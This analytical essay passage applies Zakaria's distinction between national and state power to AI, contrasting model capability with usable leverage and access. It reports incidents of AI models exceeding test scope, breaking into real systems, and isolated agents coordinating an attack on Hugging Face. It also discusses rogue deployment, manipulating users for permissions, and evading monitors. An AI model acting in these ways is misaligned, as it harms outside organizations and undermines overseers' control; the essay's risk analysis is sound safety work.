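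Some independent evidence suggests that the Japanese state was stronger than China's before either country's reforms. The economists Tuan-Hwee Sng and Chiaki Moriguchi found that Japan's rulers taxed more per head than China's before 1850, and that Qing revenue had been shrinking since about 1750 even as the population grew. Because this difference predates the reforms, it can help explain them without circular reasoning.

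China's poverty is another possible explanation. Fisunoglu and colleagues discuss a measure of surplus output, which subtracts a subsistence allowance of $3 a day for each person. By that measure, much of China's huge output was unavailable to any government because people needed it to live. But the Japanese were not much richer per head. Fisunoglu and colleagues also cite North Vietnam, which mobilized better than the wealthier South, as evidence that poor societies can produce military power.

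China and Japan also faced different dangers. The Qing were fighting the Taiping Rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, while European armies attacked the coast. Japan had years of warning because Dutch and Chinese ships brought news of the Opium Wars to Nagasaki. Linde Desmaele, writing in the forum published by Meibauer and colleagues, adds that declining powers are often slow to copy others because past success has convinced them of their superiority. That would be a matter of willingness, which is hard to separate from ability under Taliaferro's definition because he treats state power as partly a product of nationalism and ideology.

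Taliaferro's model explains how states prepare to fight, not whether they expand. A country could copy European armies purely to defend itself. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, which fits Zakaria's hypothesis well enough. But the weak Qing state reconquered Xinjiang, a region about three times the size of France, in the late 1870s, paying for the campaign partly with loans from foreign banks.

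### Russia before 2022

Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, question the assumption that a government with more resources automatically builds a stronger military. Their example is Russia. The political scientist Elias Götz reports that Russian taxes rose from 9.2 percent of output in 1998 to 24.5 percent in 2006, and he thinks this recovery allowed Russia to adopt a more assertive policy toward the Baltic states. Borges and colleagues reply that serious military reform began only after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008.

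Russia won that war in five days, but its forces performed badly. Some officers had to use civilian cell phones to give orders, and the defense minister admitted that only 10 percent of the army's equipment was modern. That October he announced sweeping reforms, and at the end of 2010 the government approved a 20-trillion-ruble rearmament program. Officials said that about 60 percent of the equipment was modern by the end of 2017, and 67 percent two years later. Russia tried out the new equipment in Crimea and then, on a larger scale, in Syria.

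Borges and colleagues derive a "conditional" model from this history. In it, state capacity leads to military power only after a shock makes leaders reconsider what their forces need. The leaders then modernize the forces and test them in smaller wars before confronting a major threat. Borges and colleagues present Russia as a plausibility probe, an illustration of a theory that still needs testing on other cases.

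Their own evidence suggests another reading of the years before 2008. The Russian government abandoned a rearmament program it had started in 2000, and another, announced in 2006, achieved little. An attempt to replace conscripts with professional soldiers between 2003 and 2007 also failed. So Russian leaders were trying to modernize before the shock in Georgia, but they may have lacked the ability to get results from the money. That would be a failure of direction or administration, which the rising tax share concealed.

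The tax figures probably overstate the improvement, because oil prices rose roughly fivefold between 1998 and 2006 and, as Hanson and Sigman note, mineral revenue takes little administrative capacity to collect. Relative political capacity was designed to correct for this by predicting higher taxes where mining is a larger part of the economy.

Borges and colleagues try to explain balancing, which means building up or using military power against a threat. They treat Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as balancing against the West, relying partly on Vladimir Putin's justification for it. Under Zakaria's definition, both the invasion and the 2014 annexation of Crimea were expansion. Putin's talk of defense can't settle which description is better, just as Benjamin Tracy's couldn't in 1889.

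If the outcome is balancing against the West, Russian policy lagged well behind Russian revenue, and the conditional model helps to explain the delay. If the outcome is expansion, the delay was much shorter. Russia fought Georgia in 2008, before the reforms, and afterward kept troops in two breakaway regions that it recognized as independent countries.

Zakaria's emphasis on leaders' perceptions also fits Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than any measure of Russia's actual power. Russian commanders sent columns toward Kyiv expecting to take it quickly, but withdrew from the area about five weeks later.

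## Whether usable leverage is to an AI system what state power is to a country

A government can use only the part of its country's wealth that it can obtain and direct. An AI system, however capable, can affect the world only through the tools and permissions it has or can get. If the two limits work alike, the American case suggests that a capable system could have small effects for a long time and then much larger ones once it gained more access, even if the system itself did not change.

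None of the work on AI discussed below takes this comparison from Zakaria. The history of the United States in 1880 is not evidence about AI systems, so the strength of the comparison depends on how closely its parts correspond.

### One model with four kinds of access

An AI system's capability is what it could do if it had suitable tools, access and time. Its affordances are the tools, permissions, resources and connections it actually has in a given setting. Its usable leverage is the effect it can have on the world with its capability and the affordances it has or can obtain.

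Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety group Apollo Research, make similar distinctions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They define affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" and treat permissions separately, as a system's authorizations to use them. In their terms, an email account is an affordance, and a rule that a person must approve each message restricts the system's permissions. The broader sense of "affordances" covers both. They focus on these external factors because researchers still know too little about how a system's own capabilities and tendencies would contribute to a loss of control.

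Suppose a model is good at repairing software, and a company's payroll program has underpaid some of its 5,000 employees. The model is the same in every row of this example.

| Access | What the model can do about the error | What a bad mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, with code that an engineer pastes in | Suggest a repair | Waste the engineer's afternoon |
| Can read all the company's code | Find the error itself | Send engineers after the wrong fault |
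| Can change code once an engineer approves | Repair the program | Break it, if the engineer misses the mistake |
| Can change live code and send payments | Repair the program and pay the missing wages | Pay 5,000 people the wrong amount |

Capability is the same in every row, but leverage rises a great deal from the first row to the last. A somewhat weaker model in the last row would have more leverage than a better one in the first, just as a smaller economy with a well-organized government can have more usable power than a larger one.

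A real case shows how much one connection can matter. In a security exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

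Without the connection, the same behavior would probably have stayed inside the simulation. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the connection was part of the test setup and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The connection made outside effects possible but not certain, since the model took no such actions in the other 34 runs.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader version of the distinction. They think that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" conflates capability with power, which is roughly the ability to change one's surroundings. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

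Stix and colleagues start from a similar distinction but are much more pessimistic. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to put AI systems into more important work with wider access. Society would then probably reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The distinction between capability and power therefore doesn't favor optimists or pessimists, who disagree mainly about whether people will keep access narrow despite this pressure.

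### Fitting the parts together

The analogy with Zakaria's theory looks like this:

| Zakaria's theory | AI |
|---|---|
| National power | Capability |
| State power | Usable leverage |
| Presidents and secretaries of state | The AI system, with whatever aims it has |
| Congress, which can refuse money or a treaty | Developers and operators, who can refuse tools or permissions |
| Expansion abroad | Wider effects on the world |

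Writing leverage as capability multiplied by access, like the earlier formula for a government's usable power, may oversimplify it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying such factors into one universal measure, because different dangers depend on them in different ways. For instance, a person can do serious harm with a system that has very little autonomy, while a system acting against its operators' wishes would need a good deal of it.

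They compare two quantities instead:

Gap = capability of AI systems − capacity for control

The capacity for control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. In an invented example, if capability rises from 10 to 14 while the capacity for control rises from 8 to 11, the gap grows from 2 to 3 even though control has improved. Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a growing gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin to begin with.

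Like state power, leverage is partly relative. Permission to change live code gives a system less leverage if engineers notice a bad change within a minute than if they notice it after a month.

Permissions also resemble votes in the Senate in that many, such as permission to send payments, are either granted or not. A model's leverage can therefore rise sharply in an afternoon while its capability stays the same.

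### Whether access is holding anything back

William Seward's treaties and speeches show that he wanted far more territory than he could get, and records like these let Zakaria assume that American leaders' ambition was roughly constant. There is much less reason to assume that an AI system has steady aims that its limited access keeps it from achieving.

"Aim" can mean only that a system tends to bring about the same kind of outcome in many different settings, whether or not it feels anything. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a system could come to seek resources without anything like human ambition. A system working toward some other objective may do better with more resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action, so it may choose actions that secure them. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints and doesn't hold for every capable AI.

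That argument has the same role as Zakaria's premise that states seek influence, but an AI system's aims have a different source. Congress could refuse Seward money but could not change what he wanted, whereas a developer can restrict a model's access and also try to shape its aims through training. If the training works, the model may have no aims that the restrictions would need to block.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assesses aims and access separately. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three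 for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures.

The analogy fits poorly here because the United States of the 1880s had plenty of resources that its leaders couldn't use, whereas the AI agents of early 2026 were short of resources.

METR staff reached a similar view of the models Anthropic had in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. (A misaligned model has aims its developers did not intend.) But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. On that reading, the models were more like Denmark, which could not have built a great navy under any constitution, than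 like the United States in 1880.

Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. This ability matters only because the models are monitored. A model that lacks it is held back by both its own limits and the monitoring, so "limited capability" is not quite the same as a country's small economy.

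The incidents of 2026 are also evidence about aims, but they are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 overstepped while working on an assigned task. That shows a willingness to break limits during a task, which is worrying but different from a standing aim to gain influence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. These cases therefore do not show that the models would knowingly break into real systems.

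### Whether a capable system can get its own access

Economic growth helped build the American state, so national power and state power were never entirely separate. An AI system's capability and leverage may be even harder to separate, because a capable system has more ways to gain access.

The most common way for an AI system to gain more access is to be useful. People who see a model fix code well in a chat window soon want it to edit the code directly. A system might also persuade people to give it more access than they should. Stix and colleagues advise operators to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra affordances or permissions.

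An AI system can also gain access by breaking in. In the four cases that Anthropic describes, the models were accidentally connected to the internet and had the skill to turn that one affordance into several more. A much less capable model with the same connection would probably have gained no further access. A list of the access that testers thought they had granted would have missed all of this, since it would not have included the internet.

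American presidents also sometimes bypassed Congress, as Theodore Roosevelt did with the Dominican customs agreement. But he used powers and ships that earlier Congresses had provided, and senators could see what he was doing. By contrast, an AI system that broke in to get access its operators had refused might leave them believing that their refusal still held.

For this reason the definition of leverage includes the affordances a system *can obtain*, which are hard to measure. If an evaluator can learn what a system could obtain only by waiting to see what it does obtain, the concept becomes circular, like judging a government's strength by how much territory it annexed. The evaluator has to test the barriers beforehand. One way to do this is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a company's safeguards. METR drew on a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic for its assessment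 of early 2026.

Restricting access therefore protects better against a moderately capable system than against a very capable one. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as capabilities advanced. If METR was right, the same restrictions would have become less effective each time a developer trained a better model.

### Delegation instead of taxation

A state can use courts and police to collect taxes from people who would often prefer not to pay. An AI system has no comparable way to compel anyone. Companies and users give it access because they expect something in return, and they can withdraw it. In this respect even a very capable system is weaker than the American government of 1870, which could collect its tariffs by law.

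Delegated leverage can still grow quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic delegated this work voluntarily, and people supervised it.

An AI system can lead a quarter of a company's research without controlling a quarter of the company, just as a civil servant may draft nearly everything a minister signs without running the ministry. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't deprive people of power, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

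But people lose more by refusing as they come to depend on the system. The Senate could reject the annexation of Santo Domingo and lose almost nothing. A developer that withdrew a model from a quarter of its research would fall behind its competitors, at least for a while. It would still have the same formal right to refuse, but more reason not to use it.

Delegated research can also make later models more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR assessment that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In Zakaria's history the influence runs mainly from economic growth to a stronger state, but with AI, leverage also increases capability, which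 may lead a developer to delegate more.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

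Comparing AI developers and operators to Congress is also less comforting because operators decide about AI access separately. Either the Senate or the House could block a purchase of territory for the whole country, but an operator that refuses access usually affects only its own systems. If nine companies keep a model in a chat window and a tenth lets it make payments, the model has the leverage that the tenth company gave it, so the most permissive operator matters more than the average one.

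Some operators will be permissive because they have few alternatives. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that states worn down by long wars may use AI to make up for a shortage of people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. An AI system could then have a great deal of leverage because the human government is weak. They call this plausible but speculative, and note that the effect could be small or even reversed if officials used AI to support their own decisions and could still intervene.

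The analogy fits these cases better if the operator takes the president's place and the AI system is part of the nation's resources, like its steelworks. The question is then how much of AI's capability a company or government can put to its own use. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, in which people and organizations stay in control. When Claude's share of the research rose, Anthropic's usable power probably rose too, and the 26 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the gain belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic.

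The answer may also change over time. Users pursuing their own purposes could extend an AI system's reach far beyond what any of them intended, as settlers extended the American government's. Again, the system could use that reach for its own purposes only if it has any.

### Whether leverage adds up across copies

A government directs its soldiers through one chain of command. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, but often for unrelated customers. Suppose that 10,000 copies can each spend $500 a day without approval. Their combined $5 million a day works as a single budget only if they all spend it toward the same goal.

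Copies of a model don't share an account or a commander by default, so adding up their permissions will often overstate what they can do together. Zakaria would call this a question of coherence, which the Dutch Republic lacked.

An operator who checks each agent's access separately can also underestimate what the agents can do as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. It also found that agents working together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

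This is evidence that leverage can add up across copies when they find a way to communicate, at least within one company. Copies working for rival firms would find communicating harder, since they would have to get past more than one company's barriers.

Copies can also do damage together without coordinating. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if important institutions rely on the same models, their failures may become correlated. If one copy misreads a new kind of invoice, the other 9,999 may misread it the same morning. The harm adds up even though no system gains any ability to pursue an aim. Stix and colleagues also allow for such failures, since they count malfunctions unrelated to misalignment among the possible causes of a loss of control.

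### What a clean record can show

Good behavior by an AI system with little leverage is as ambiguous as American restraint after the Civil War. The system may have modest aims, or it may have larger ones that its limited access gives it no useful way to pursue.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean test can contribute. Suppose that an evaluator starts with a 10 percent estimate that a model is "risky", meaning that it would misuse wide access. A model that is not risky passes every test. If a risky model passes with probability *p*, then after one pass the evaluator should revise the estimate to:

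Chance that the model is risky = (0.1 × *p*) ÷ (0.1 × *p* + 0.9)

| Test | *p* | Estimate after one pass | Estimate after 100 independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access, where a risky model sometimes slips | 0.99 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Narrow access, where misbehavior would gain it nothing | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Wide access | 0.5 | 5.3% | almost 0% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If a risky model would behave well in every narrow test, even a million clean results don't help the evaluator tell whether a model is risky. A long clean record becomes useful when a risky model would sometimes misbehave in the tests, provided the tests are independent. A hundred runs of nearly the same exercise may provide little more evidence than one.

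The estimate also never rises in any row, so a clean record is not evidence of hidden ambition, even when it fails to reassure. Someone who assumes that every well-behaved model is scheming and waiting for an opportunity makes the mistake that Zakaria's critics accuse him of, because good behavior and misbehavior would then both confirm the theory.

The size of a record can also mislead. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its models' transcripts and found no other case as severe. It used automated methods to select the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. The search suggests that serious incidents were rare. But four in 481 million doesn't measure how often the models misbehave when they have the opportunity, because in the great majority of those transcripts the model apparently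 had no connection to outside systems it might have harmed.

Cases in which a model had *more* access than usual are more informative, although an accident is a bad way to collect them. The 43 runs by the UK institute are a direct, if small, sample of what Mythos 5 did with an internet connection and without its usual safeguards. Failed attempts are useful too, and operators can record them. A request for permissions that a task doesn't need, or an attempt to get past a barrier, is the closest equivalent to one of Seward's rejected treaties.

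In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic uses good conduct as evidence but also tries to learn about its models' aims directly. It draws on how earlier models turned out, experience with training processes designed to produce bad results, and the particular training that its current models received. The company lists weaknesses in its own case, including that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it trains larger ones. If a model recognizes that a test of wide access is a test, the result may be no better evidence than one from the second row of the table.

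Jurkovic and colleagues found all this "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based on limited capability also stops holding as capabilities grow. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field as a whole has no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests companies report.

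In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because the good record of current models, under the access they had, does not establish how other models would behave or how the same models would behave with more access.

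### Widening access in steps

An operator can expand a model's access gradually. It can let the model read code for a month, then propose changes, then make small ones, checking the results at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this to happen by default, with systems having to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusts them with important ones. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, a long-standing rule in computer security.

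Developers can also test the same model, with the same training, under several levels of access. Historians have no such option, since they cannot rerun Ulysses Grant's presidency with a friendlier Senate to see what he would have done. Developers can watch the tests closely and use a sealed copy of the real setting when mistakes would do harm.

People can also take back access they have given an AI system, as Congress took back the president's tariff powers in 1894. Internet access was standard in the UK institute's cyber tests when Mythos 5 overstepped, but it no longer is. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

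Other delegations proved harder to reverse. The American army stayed larger after the war with Spain, and a company that has reorganized its work around an AI system may find it just as hard to go back. Some actions can't be undone, for example because revoking a model's access to payments doesn't recover money it has already sent.

Stepwise testing works best when misuse grows gradually with access, so that a small overreach at one level warns the operator before the next. It works badly if a system would misuse access only above some threshold, because every earlier step would show no problem. Operators can't rule out such a threshold by taking smaller steps, though smaller steps limit the damage at each one.

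How quickly an operator expands a model's access matters as much as how much access it adds each time. The operator needs time to see what the model has done with its existing access before granting more, and pressure from competitors may not leave enough time for that.
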